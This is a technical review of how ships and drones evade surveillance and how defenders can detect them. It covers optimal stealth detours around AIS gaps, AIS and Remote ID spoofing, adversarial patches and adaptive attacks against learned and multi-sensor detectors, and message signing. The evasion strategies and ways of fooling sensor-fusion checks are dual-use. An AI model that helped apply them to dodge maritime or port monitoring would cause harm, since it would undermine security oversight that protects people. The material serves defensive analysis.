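A delay of less than an hour cut the detection rate from over 99% to 22%. The two late looks made detection worse than using AIS alone. The ship was almost back on its expected course by then, so the looks added hardly any evidence of a detour, but they gave the detector eight more measurements that could vary by chance. A version of the test that is given the time of each course change avoids this problem, but a defender will seldom have that information.

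The researchers also tried the detector on a real cargo ship in the Pacific. It had stopped its engines about 1,700 miles from the Galápagos Islands and drifted while four tuna-fishing vessels came alongside in turn, each for about 12 hours, long enough to transfer a substantial cargo. They deleted two stretches of the ship's AIS track, one with the detour and one without. The detector raised an alarm only for the stretch with the detour, at a nominal false-alarm rate of one in a million. This result is encouraging, but two gaps in one ship's track are too few to confirm such a low rate.

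### The least detectable detour

The cargo ship's crew presumably had not planned its path to defeat this test. In 2019, d'Afflisio, Aubry and colleagues calculated what a crew that knew the test could have done (*Optimal Stealth Trajectory Design to Deceive Anomaly Detection Process*). They deleted 145.5 hours of the same track, about six days, and searched for the path with the lowest λ that still let the ship reach the meeting point, wait there and return. The ship's AIS was off, so only satellites could observe it, and its crew knew in advance when they would.

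*Maritime anomaly detection based on statistical methodologies* (d'Afflisio, 2022) reports that the worst-case path was harder to detect than the real one, and that the detector did little better than chance on it. No ship sailed the worst-case path, and the researchers had to assume what the normal route would have been during the gap.

The length of the gap probably explains much of this result. The published settings imply that after 145.5 hours without an observation, even an honest ship's predicted position would have a standard deviation of about 440 kilometres east–west and 19 kilometres north–south. A large detour can look ordinary against such a vague prediction. The case shows that the detector could fail after six days without an observation, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform after a gap of a few hours.

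*Optimal Opponent Stealth Trajectory Planning Based on an Efficient Optimization Technique* (Aubry, Braca and colleagues, 2021), which extends the study, proved that its method finds the lowest possible λ under the model. This gives a defender a floor, because any other path that meets the same conditions is at least as detectable. But the method divides the path into a fixed number of legs, and a ship that could change velocity more often might achieve a lower λ.

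d'Afflisio also gives results for simulated voyages. When the only look in a 15-hour gap came near its start, the detector again did little better than chance against the worst-case path. It caught a simple detour to the same meeting point about 80% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With three looks spread over the gap, the worst-case path became much easier to detect, though still far harder than the simple detour. A test on simple detours would therefore have greatly overstated how well the detector performs against an informed crew.

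Detection improved when the meeting point was further from the normal route and worsened as the gap between AIS reports grew. Beyond a certain gap length, the detection probability fell abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The defender therefore needs an independent observation of the ship before a gap grows that long, because the next AIS report may come too late to reveal anything.

### Choosing when to look

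The same calculation can help a defender schedule observations. For each possible schedule, the defender finds the ship's least detectable path and its λ, then chooses the schedule with the highest λ. In this invented example, the defender can take only one satellite image, and the ship can make its detour early or late in the gap.

| Time of the image | λ for an early detour | λ for a late detour | λ if the ship knows the time |
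|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Late | 1 | 16 | 1 |

If the ship will learn the schedule, the defender's best choice is to take the image in the middle. The earlier formula then gives a 37% chance of detecting the detour at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A defender who can keep the time secret does better by choosing early or late at random. Whatever the ship does, the image then has an equal chance of giving λ = 16 or λ = 1, so the average detection probability is (95% + 9%) / 2 = 52%.

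Real schedules are harder to optimise because satellites follow fixed orbits and other users compete for their time. d'Afflisio and colleagues point out that their method can identify the best observation times, but they do not report testing such a schedule. d'Afflisio lists satellite scheduling and patrol routing as future work. Detectors could also be designed to account for an attacker's ability to stay hidden. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) notes that relatively few studies do this, although many use that ability to design attacks.

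### Do the assumptions hold?

The worst-case studies assume that the crew knows every time at which a satellite might observe the ship. This is partly realistic because some satellite orbits are public. But a satellite that passes overhead doesn't necessarily take an image, and a crew can't look up the route of a patrol aircraft. d'Afflisio tested a path planned for several neighbouring observation times in case the crew did not know the exact one. The path remained hard to detect at those times, so a crew's slight uncertainty about the schedule gives the defender little protection. An unexpected observation in the middle of the gap, when the ship was far from its normal route, was much more effective.

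The motion model may be wrong even for an honest ship. The detector treats the ship's preferred velocity as known, and a small error in it matters over a long gap. In the 12-hour simulation, an honest ship that travelled 0.1 metres per second (about 0.2 knots) faster than expected would reappear 4.3 kilometres ahead of its predicted position. That gives a λ of about 3.5, slightly more than the simulated detour produced in the AIS reports alone. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would flag such ships about 12% of the time.

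A defender could allow for this error by widening the expected range of positions, but that would make real detours harder to detect. Preferred velocities also change for ordinary reasons. d'Afflisio notes that one region may have several normal routes, and that traffic patterns from 2019 no longer applied after the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted shipping. The model describes ships between course changes in open water, so it fits fishing vessels and harbour traffic poorly.

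D'Afflisio and colleagues also assume that an earlier stage of processing has matched each observation to the correct ship. A radar echo or a bright spot in a satellite image does not include an identity number, so this assumption is more plausible in the open ocean than in a crowded strait. If the defender attributes a neighbour's echo to the silent ship, the test may flag an honest crew or miss a dishonest one.

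The studies follow only one ship, but a rendezvous needs two. If each ship independently had a 37% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. In practice, the other vessel may be a fishing boat with no AIS and no predictable route, which would add little to the chance of detection.

The path is also the least detectable only under this test. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues list other anomalies that AIS detectors look for, including a late arrival in port, a close approach between two vessels and entry into a forbidden zone. A path that keeps λ low might still make the ship late. The gap itself is also evidence, but it is weak because, according to *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023), AIS tracks often contain large blind spots.

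### A false track instead of silence

A crew can avoid a suspicious gap by broadcasting false positions. *Malicious AIS Spoofing and Abnormal Stealth Deviations* (d'Afflisio, Braca and Willett, 2021) extends the statistical approach to this case. Its detector uses radar or satellite observations that the crew cannot alter, and jointly tests whether the AIS reports are true and whether the ship has left its route. This gives four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

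In simulations that d'Afflisio describes, one of the better decision rules was right 64% of the time with two AIS reports and two radar looks. Four AIS reports and three radar looks raised this to 85%, and a fifth AIS report, with some of the reports at different times, raised it to 97%. Additional false reports can help the defender by providing more claims to compare with the radar evidence.

However, the researchers chose the false tracks as examples and did not optimise them to defeat the detector. False reports were harder to detect when the false track was closer to the ship's normal route, where a dishonest crew would probably put it. The 97% therefore measures performance against an uninformed crew, and nobody has reported the worst case for a crew that knows the detector's rules.

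### Does the theory apply to learned detectors?

Neural networks such as the one built by Nguyen and colleagues learn normal routes from data and use no equation for λ. Even so, the limit set by the Kullback-Leibler divergence applies to them, because it depends on the data and not on the method of analysis. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) proves that when the divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guess. For small values, *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) uses a bound that amounts to

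detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᴰ)

If D is 0.01, the difference can be at most 10 percentage points. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could then catch at most 11% of deviating ships, however much training data it had.

Nobody knows the true value of D for real shipping. The λ in the worst-case studies gives D only if ships move as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model assumes. A neural network may learn regularities that this model leaves out, such as where ships of a certain type usually slow down, and could then detect a path that the statistical test misses. It could also use other data, such as the cargo or the destination, which cannot lower D.

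The theory also doesn't guarantee that a learned detector will come close to the limit. A network may respond strongly to a harmless detail of a track and hardly at all to a real detour. The floor from the worst-case studies doesn't apply to a network either, since the path with the lowest λ need not get the lowest network score. Part of the problem is that the statistical test has an explicit alternative to normal behaviour, while *Adaptive Sparsified Graph Learning Framework for Vessel Behavior Anomalies* (2025) notes that there is no universal criterion for an anomaly at sea.

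As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on a learned detector that analyses ship tracks, so experiments are still needed to show how easily an informed crew could fool one. Related systems have done poorly. *STEP* (2025) tested four neural networks that predict how road users will move, and small, deliberate changes to the recorded paths made most of them much less accurate. Changes designed against one network were often about as harmful to another, so an attacker might not need access to the target network. One network, ADAPT, largely withstood changes designed against the others, possibly because the researchers had smoothed the altered paths to keep them physically reasonable.

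*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes a more dangerous failure, in which a car follows a path to a collision while the network predicts it will pass safely. For drones, *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) and *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) study false GPS signals that push a drone off course without alerting its own anomaly detector.

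These results suggest that ship-track networks could have a similar weakness, but they don't show how serious it would be. A neural network for road traffic predicts the next few seconds of movement from precise measurements, while a maritime detector uses hours of irregular reports. Ships also respond slowly to their controls, which limits the detours they can actually make but not the false tracks they can broadcast over AIS.

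## Does combining sensors stop evasion?

A second sensor gives the defender evidence that an intruder may be unable to falsify. It helps most when an attack affects only one sensor and the system treats disagreement between sensors as a warning. It helps little when every sensor detects the object but all the readings look harmless. Researchers have tested combined systems against natural noise, false ship contacts and simulated boat attacks, but seldom against attacks designed to defeat the combination.

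### Detecting an object and agreeing what it is

Suppose a harbour has a radar and a camera, with software that labels each vessel in the picture by type. A presence check asks whether both sensors detect something in the same place. A consistency check asks whether their measurements could belong to the same object. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, uses this distinction to analyse attacks by uncrewed boats carrying explosives:

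| Vessel | Radar | Camera | Presence check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fishing boat | Ordinary movement | "Fishing boat" | No alarm | No alarm |
| Attack boat hidden from the camera (suppression) | Unusual movement | Nothing | Alarm | No label to compare |
| Attack boat that resembles a fishing boat (disguise) | Unusual movement | "Fishing boat" | No alarm | Alarm |
| Disguised attack boat that also moves like a fishing boat | Ordinary movement | "Fishing boat" | No alarm | No alarm |

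The presence check catches suppression because fooling the camera leaves the radar echo unchanged. It misses disguise because it counts detections and ignores labels. Neither check can catch the attack in the last row, though the imitation restricts how the boat can move.

A presence check can also test a ship's reported position. If the position is within radar range and the radar finds nothing there, the report is probably false. A ship that falsifies its position can therefore create two mismatches, a report without an echo at the false position and an echo without a report at the true one. The defender can see each mismatch only if a radar covers that position.

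Missing detections are also common when nobody is attacking. The camera models that Reifschneider trained missed 4–9% of undisguised uncrewed boats in single images, and many small craft have no AIS equipment because they aren't required to carry it. A presence check that raised an alarm at every missing detection would soon tire its operators with false alarms, so it has to wait for several images and allow for what each sensor can be expected to detect.

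### One sensor or several?

The rule for combining sensors can matter as much as their number. In this invented example, each of three sensors detects 90% of drones and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the sensors' errors are independent. A suppressed sensor never detects the drone.

| Rule for an alarm | Detected, no attack | Detected, one sensor suppressed | Detected, two suppressed | False-alarm rate |
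|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 3.0% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 81% | 0% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |

If all three sensors have to agree, an intruder can choose the easiest one to fool, which makes the system easier to evade than a single good sensor. If an alarm from any one sensor is enough, the intruder has to fool all three, but false alarms triple. A drone that flies without a radio link already evades the radio sensor, so if the operator requires two detections, it has to evade only one of the other two.

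Real errors are not independent either. A distant drone is faint to a microphone and small to a camera, and heavy rain interferes with both sensors. The table therefore overstates how much extra sensors help in bad conditions.

### Drone detectors with three sensors

Most learned systems merge the sensors' scores, or the features behind them, into one score instead of counting votes. In *TRIDENT*, Alla, Yahia and Loscri (2025) built such a system from a microphone, a camera and a 2.4 GHz radio receiver. They recorded two small DJI drones from within about 50 metres, at a stadium and at an urban site near an airport. The test set had 33 ten-second clips, cut into 1,320 quarter-second segments.

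Alla and colleagues then added heavy noise to all three inputs. The table lists the network that did best in that noise for each sensor, then the best pair and the best combination of three.

| Sensors | Accuracy, real recordings | Accuracy, heavy noise | Drones detected, heavy noise | False-alarm rate, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 90.0% | 63.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 97.0% | 64.0% | 100% | 99% |
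| Radio | 92.8% | 66.5% | 92.1% | 78.3% |
| Microphone and radio | 97.1% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 11.0% |
| All three | 96.9% | 83.3% | 75.5% | 3.1% |

A system that always answered "drone" would score 63.6%, because 840 of the 1,320 segments contain one. In heavy noise, the single sensors did little better than that, but the combination remained useful. Combining sensors brought no such gain on the real recordings, where a different radio network scored 98.4% by itself, more than the three sensors together.

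Combining sensors probably helps less in noise than it appears to in the table. The single sensors raised false alarms on 78–100% of the segments without drones, so their thresholds were clearly wrong for those conditions. In the best combination of three, the microphone network labelled every segment "drone", even in the real recordings, and the camera network found only 2% of drones in heavy noise. Averaging these two one-sided scores with the radio score may help partly by moving the threshold to a better value. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show how much the extra sensors contributed, but Alla and colleagues do not give one.

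Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, retested combinations of sensors on the same recordings. With noisy sound and video but clean radio, their working systems were 92–97.5% accurate. With noise on all three, accuracy fell to 64–66%, close to that of always answering "drone". Alla and colleagues had reported 83% accuracy in their own test with noise on all three. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public data lack the raw radio samples that Golovchits and colleagues needed to reproduce the original radio noise. They do suggest that resistance to one kind of noise doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

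### A sensor that is confident and wrong

Noise usually makes a sensor less certain, and a combined system can learn to give an uncertain sensor less weight. A designed attack can make a sensor both wrong and confident. Golovchits and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but one of their methods shows why it is a problem.

Each sensor's network divides its belief between "drone" (d), "no drone" (n) and an unassigned remainder that represents uncertainty (u), so that d + n + u = 1. The Dempster-Shafer rule, a standard way to combine uncertain evidence, merges two sensors as follows:

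combined d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / (1 − C)

combined u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

C = d₁n₂ + n₁d₂ measures the conflict between them. A sensor that knows nothing has u = 1 and doesn't change the result.

Suppose a microphone correctly assigns a belief of 0.8 to "drone" and leaves 0.2 unassigned. An attacker has made the radio detector assign 0.9 to "no drone" and leave 0.1 unassigned. The conflict is 0.72, and the combination rule gives 0.29 for "drone" and 0.64 for "no drone", with an uncertainty of 0.07. This result is wrong, and its uncertainty is lower than either sensor's even though the two contradict each other. Golovchits and colleagues added a fallback for extreme conflict that trusts the more certain sensor, which in this example would be the one under attack.

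In tests, the rule was 97.5% accurate, against 97.2% for simple averaging, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ignoring a sensor for a short time whenever its uncertainty was high reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and an attacker might be able to trigger that response on purpose. An alarm for strong disagreement would be more useful against an attacker than a better way of averaging, because it would alert the operator that one of the sensors must be wrong.

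A shortage of suitable data limits all such work. *DroneShield-AI* gives no accuracy for its combined system because its radio, sound and image data were collected separately, never from the same drone at the same time. Its neural network for sound reached 98.1% accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret because a baseline using four simple statistics reached 93.3% on the same clips. The baseline scored so high because the recordings without drones came from unrelated sources. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* reports that combining the two sensors improved detection outdoors, again with no attacker present.

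Alla and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how their system combined its sensors could manipulate the reliability of each one. They did not test this, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published an attack designed for a drone detector that combines sound, radio and video.

### Radar, AIS and camera at sea

Ship detection has at least one test with deliberate attacks. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, used AIS, radar and camera data from the *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates off the English coast. Three object-detection models searched the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS chart for contacts, meaning apparent ships or other objects, and gave each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then applied three validation steps:

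- Multisensor validation: do the other sources show a matching contact where they should?
- Position validation: do the contacts coincide once the software has converted radar and camera positions to the same coordinates?
- Metadata validation: does the ship's size according to AIS fit the size of its radar echo?

The size check addresses a weakness the researchers found in a basic combination of sensors. A false AIS message reporting a position near a buoy could pass as a ship, because the buoy produced a real echo. If the message identifies the ship as an oil tanker, the buoy's echo is far too small to match.

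Each step raises or lowers the original confidence by a fixed amount:

final score = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, limited to the range 0 to 1

C₀ is the original confidence, δ is the size of each adjustment, and s is +1 if the contact passes the step and −1 if it fails. If each adjustment is 0.3 and a false contact starts at 0.7, its score falls to 0 when it fails all three steps but rises to 1 when it fails only one. Walter and colleagues also describe a variant that applies the limits after every step. In that variant, the same contact ends at 0.7 if it fails only the last step, and at 1 if it fails only the first or second. In both versions, a contact can fail a check and still look credible. The system shows the score to a remote operator and doesn't delete the contact.

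The researchers measured the mean squared error, the average of (truth − score)², where truth is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A lower error is better.

| Test | Models without the checks | Combined score | Conventional defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Altered pixels in the displays | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Adversarial patch seen by the camera | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
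| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

The study's summary gives a reduction in loss of "up to 100%" for spoofing, a figure reached with one spoofed contact. The reduction was 20% with three and 29% with five. With the checks, average confidence in the false contacts was still 0.69 with three and 0.64 with five, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 without them. An operator would probably have taken many of the false contacts seriously.

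Walter and colleagues say that more spoofed contacts give the checks more information to work with. This fits the improvement from three to five contacts but not the much larger deterioration from one to three. A likelier explanation is that a single false contact has nothing to match it, while several false AIS and radar contacts can sometimes confirm one another. Presence checks are weak against this because they treat a second detection as corroboration without testing whether the same attacker produced both.

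The patch made the camera model report an object that did not exist. Combining sensors could expose the error because neither radar nor AIS showed anything there, while adversarial training relied on the camera image alone.

Image compression defended against altered pixels better than the combined score did because it removes fine detail, including much of the alteration. Walter and colleagues object that compression also removes small, distant vessels, that its results varied more, and that other researchers have designed alterations that survive it. These objections are fair, but compression was still the better defence in that test, and an operator could use both.

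Even without an attack, the checks can give a real contact a low score. They reduced the average error on real contacts, but the spread of the errors shows that at least one scored 0.23 or less. Small boats that have no AIS and return weak echoes are at risk of such low scores, and they are the contacts a navigator most needs to notice.

### Was any attack aimed at the combined score?

Walter and colleagues did not design any of their reported attacks against the full system. They chose the altered pixels to raise the confidence that the AIS and radar models output before the validation steps. They designed the patches against the camera model alone, with full access to it. They inserted the spoofed contacts without searching for a set that would pass all three steps. An adaptive attacker would look for the combination of false signals with the highest final score, and the results for three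 and five contacts suggest that high-scoring combinations exist.

Walter and colleagues assume that radar is very hard to spoof. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary smuggler, who would need a real object of the right size or specialised equipment to spoof it, but a navy may have that equipment.

All these attacks also added contacts that weren't there, which an attacker might do to make an autonomous vessel change course. In evasion, the system overlooks or mislabels a real vessel, and the study measured neither outcome. Its results apply to evasion mainly through self-spoofing, in which a ship broadcasts a false AIS position and so creates a contact where it isn't. If radar covers that position and no other vessel is there, a defender could expect a result like that of the test with one spoofed contact.

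### Two sources with the same weakness

A consistency check requires two sources that the attacker cannot change with the same action. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that this condition can fail in self-driving cars, which often combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They 3D-printed a single object whose shape let it evade both sensors. Both sensors measure the object's surface, so the attacker had to design only one shape.

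An attacker can sometimes evade a system that combines sensors by fooling only one of them. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a network that labels the parts of a scene from colour and thermal images. The network remained vulnerable when they altered only one of the two images. It had been trained for accuracy on images that agreed, so its training did not prepare it for images that conflicted.

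A detector that combines sensors also depends on their timing. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which delaying the lidar data by one frame lowered a combined detector's average precision by 88.5%. Radar, cameras and AIS update at different rates, so a port system has to align their data before it can tell a suspicious mismatch from an old report.

*FlyTrap* (2025) provides the clearest test of an adaptive attack on a consistency check. It studies cameras that automatically follow a moving target. The defence, PercepGuard, checks whether an object's label fits the way it moves across the picture. PercepGuard's developers had reported that it caught 99% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. An attack designed to evade it set off the alarm only 2.8% of the time, less often than harmless scenes did. The label and the movement both came from the camera,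 so one attack could make them match.

Some AIS anomaly detectors compare a ship's reported type with its reported track, but the crew controls the transponder that reports both. To learn anything from the comparison, the defender needs to measure the type or the track independently.

### Boats disguised as ordinary traffic

Reifschneider applied the idea behind PercepGuard to port defence, but used radar to measure movement. To look consistent, an attacker would then have to change how the boat actually moves.

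He first tested whether a printed patch on the hull could fool the camera. Gray-box attackers knew the model's family, and black-box attackers designed the patch on one architecture and used it against another. The patches hid the boat in 18–23% of white-box attempts, 18–29% of gray-box attempts and 5–8% of black-box attempts. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so it isn't surprising that the white-box and gray-box ranges overlap. A radar presence check would detect the boat in all these cases, because the boat still returns an echo.

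In the 420 configurations Reifschneider tested, no patch made the camera label a hostile boat as a harmless one. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. But they reused a few dozen images and a single method of making patches, so the uncertainty is larger. He cites earlier work in which patches caused a car to be labelled as a bus in over 90% of trials. His result applies only to the attack he tested, and a better one might succeed.

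An attacker may not need a patch. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies on board to imitate a crew. Such a disguise requires no knowledge of the camera's software and can also deceive a human lookout. Reifschneider assumed that the disguise had worked and asked whether the boat's movement would reveal the disguise. He didn't photograph disguised boats or measure how often they fool a camera.

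With no public recordings of real attacks, he built simulated ones from a week of AIS data from the U.S. coast. Each began with the recorded approach of a harmless vessel and ended with an artificial run towards a protected site. He compared two checks, each with a limit based on normal traffic for the type of vessel that the camera reported. The first uses speed. The second uses closing rate:

closing rate = reduction in distance to the site / time taken

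Pleasure boats often go fast, so a speed check needs a high limit to avoid flagging them. Far fewer of them head quickly towards a particular berth, so the limit on closing rate, the speed at which a boat nears the berth, can be stricter. In simulated direct approaches by boats labelled as recreational, at speeds that many genuine pleasure boats reach, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% and the speed check 12%. Most of the speed check's few alarms also occurred in the harmless recordings used to build the simulations, so the 12% overstates how well it detected the approaches. The best of the more elaborate statistical models flagged about 80%.

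The camera contributed little to this result. When Reifschneider used the same closing-rate limit for every type of vessel, the check still flagged 90–91% of these approaches, so most detections needed only the radar measurement. Comparing the camera's label with the vessel's movement added 3 to 5 percentage points. The label mattered far more for boats disguised as sailing vessels. The check flagged all nine of those simulated attacks with a separate limit for sailing vessels and none with the shared limit, though the nine came from only five recorded voyages.

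Unlike Walter and colleagues, Reifschneider simulated attackers who knew the defence and chose their movements to avoid it. Some of these attackers got past both checks, but had to take longer to reach the site. The extra time helps the defender only if a patrol or lookout has another reason to notice the boat.

A correct alarm can also come too late. In one set of simulated attacks that began within 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) of the site, the closing-rate check gave a median of 2.3 minutes' warning.

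The tests were entirely digital and used AIS tracks in place of radar data. Real radar loses targets, produces false echoes and can confuse two boats that pass close together, and many of the small craft the system would have to assess never appear in AIS data. Like d'Afflisio and colleagues, Reifschneider assumed that the system always matched its observations to the right vessel. He presents the work as a way to compare defences and choose what to test next, and the detection rates are not estimates of how well the system would perform in a working port.

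### How many alarms would be real?

Counting an alarm from either check, the false-alarm rate on recorded harmless traffic was 4.9% (37 of 757 encounters). Recreational craft caused 31 of the 37 false alarms. Their rate was 12.3% (31 of 253), compared with about 1.2% (6 of 504) for the remaining encounters. Recreational craft are also the most believable disguise for a fast attacker.

Even 4.9% is high when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 harmless vessels and one hostile one approach a port, and the system detects 95% of hostile vessels. The expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.049 = 49, and the expected number of real ones is 0.95:

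share of alarms that are real = 0.95 / (0.95 + 49) ≈ 1.9%

| Traffic | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 harmless vessels | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 4.9% | 49 | 1.9% |
| Recreational craft only | 12.3% | 123 | 0.8% |
| Rate needed for half of all alarms to be real | 0.095% | 0.95 | 50% |

One hostile vessel in 1,000 is also a pessimistic assumption for most ports. A port with 200 approaches a day and no attacks would get about 10 false alarms a day, or nearly 3,600 a year.

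Requiring a second check to agree would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the two checks' errors were independent. The speed check raised 21 false alarms and the closing-rate check about 32. With independent errors, both would have wrongly flagged about one vessel. They both flagged 16, because a harmless boat hurrying towards a berth tends to exceed both limits. Requiring both alarms would also have cut detection of the slower direct approaches to about 12%, the rate of the weaker check.

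A second look helps more if it uses different evidence. Suppose an operator with a zoom camera clears 90% of the harmless vessels that the system flags and keeps 90% of the hostile ones. About 5 of the 49 false alarms would remain, and roughly 15% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a good disguise is meant to pass visual inspection, so the operator may clear the hostile boat along with the harmless ones. If there is time, a radio call or a patrol boat would provide more independent evidence. Reifschneider therefore recommends using the checks to decide which vessels deserve attention first, and advises against letting them trigger an interception automatically.

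## What would authenticated transponder messages change?

A digital signature on every AIS message would expose invented ships and ships that use another ship's identity. It would not expose a false position that a ship sends under its own name, whether its crew is lying or a counterfeit GPS signal has misled them. As of late 2026, ships can still comply with international rules by sending unsigned AIS messages, and the U.S. identification rule for drones does not require signatures either.

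### Why a receiver cannot tell who sent a message

An AIS position report is 168 bits long, and 30 of those bits hold the sender's identity number, the MMSI. Any AIS transceiver or programmable radio can transmit under any MMSI (*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, 2026). Each transmission also includes a 16-bit checksum, which lets receivers discard messages that noise has corrupted. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because its formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone can compute a correct one.

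Levy and colleagues describe an experiment that sent false AIS signals over distances of up to 16.5 kilometres. In one real case, near Elba in December 2019, false messages showed many Dutch naval vessels that did not exist. Some forged messages are never broadcast by radio. In 2021 someone inserted false tracks of warships off Crimea into public ship-tracking websites, apparently through the data links from shore stations. Ships in the area would have seen nothing unusual on their own receivers.

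### Signing and verifying a message

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The sender keeps the private key, kₛ, secret and makes the public key, kₚ, available to everyone. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one in practice. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025) sets out the procedure, which for a ship would run as follows:

1. The ship computes a signature from its message m: s = sign(m, kₛ).
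2. It transmits both m and s.
3. The receiver computes verify(kₚ, m, s). The result is "true" only if the matching private key produced s for exactly this message.
4. The receiver checks that a trusted authority has certified kₚ as the key of the ship with that MMSI.

If anyone changes a single digit of the position, step 3 fails. Without step 4, a forger could create a new pair of keys and publish the public one under another ship's name. The signature also has to cover the time of transmission, or an attacker could record a genuine message and replay it later.

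The General Lighthouse Authorities of the UK and Ireland, which look after lighthouses and buoys, tested signed AIS messages in September 2024, as described in *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026). From a laboratory beside the port of Felixstowe, engineers broadcast a virtual buoy, which exists only on electronic charts. It was a north cardinal mark, which means ships should pass north of a danger. The signature followed in a separate message over the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a newer radio system that includes AIS and adds faster channels.

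To simulate an attack, the engineers then sent an unsigned message with the same name, identity number and position, but described the buoy as a south cardinal mark. On the test ship, the regular AIS and chart displays immediately replaced the true mark with the false one. An experimental receiver on the same ship verified the genuine message, and its chart kept the correct mark.

This was a proof of concept with one buoy and one kind of forgery. It did not address the hardest practical question, how to treat unsigned messages when most honest ships don't sign theirs. A display that hid every unsigned ship would be dangerous, but if it showed them all, a forger could leave out the signature. A public list of the ships that always sign would solve part of the problem, because an unsigned message claiming to come from one of them would be suspect. But a forger could still invent a ship that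 isn't on the list, and it would look like an honest ship with old equipment.

### Four kinds of false track

Suppose that every ship had to sign its messages and every receiver checked them.

| Case | Valid signature for the claimed ship? | Does the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented ship | No | Yes |
| Copied identity | No | Yes |
| Ship misled by false GPS | Yes | No |
| Ship that signs its own false position | Yes | No |

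Exposing invented ships and copied identities depends on careful control of the keys. An owner who tricks the authority into registering a ship that doesn't exist will receive a genuine certificate for it. A crew could also move a transponder, with its key, to another vessel. The signature identifies the key, and only good records connect that key to a particular hull.

In the third case, the ship signs whatever position its navigation system supplies, so the ships that appeared to jump to a Jordanian airport would all have sent valid signatures. Authenticating the satellite signal would deal with this problem closer to its source. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, began operational authentication of its navigation messages in July 2025, according to *TBRD*, a proposal for signing drone broadcasts (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025). This helps only receivers that check the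 authentication, and an attacker may still mislead them by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay.

A signature can help an investigator establish which ship broadcast a false position, although it doesn't show that the position is false. At present, the owner of a tanker with a false track can claim that another vessel used its number. A valid signature would make that explanation much less likely. The investigator would still have to rule out a broken receiver and outside GPS interference.

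Signatures would not help when a ship stops transmitting, because there is no message to check. They may not prevent flooding either, because a receiver has to process a forged message before it can reject it. Levy and colleagues cite a test in which researchers sent 200,000 false AIS messages, and nearly 90% of the receiver configurations slowed down, stopped responding or crashed.

### Drone Remote ID

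Remote ID is a broadcast by which a drone reports its identity and position to anyone nearby. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists what the FAA requires from a standard Remote ID drone:

- a serial number or session ID
- the drone's position, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of the control station
- the time and any emergency status

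Like AIS, Remote ID relies on self-reported data. It also gives the pilot's location, so a false message could send the police to the wrong place. Veara and colleagues describe an attacker who records a legitimate drone's broadcasts and replays them near a stadium during a flight ban, making an innocent operator appear to be breaking the law. They also describe a smuggler who flies to a prison under a copied identity, so the drone looks compliant and guards may delay their response.

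The FAA rule does not require authentication. ASTM F3411-22a, the technical standard that many manufacturers follow, includes an optional digital signature, but the observer needs an internet connection to check it with a verification service. Drones may also fly without Remote ID in areas the FAA has approved for this.

Veara and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on TESLA, an existing protocol for authenticating broadcasts. Before the flight, the operator's phone chooses a random final key Kₙ and derives the earlier keys from it with a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

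Kᵢ₋₁ = F(Kᵢ)

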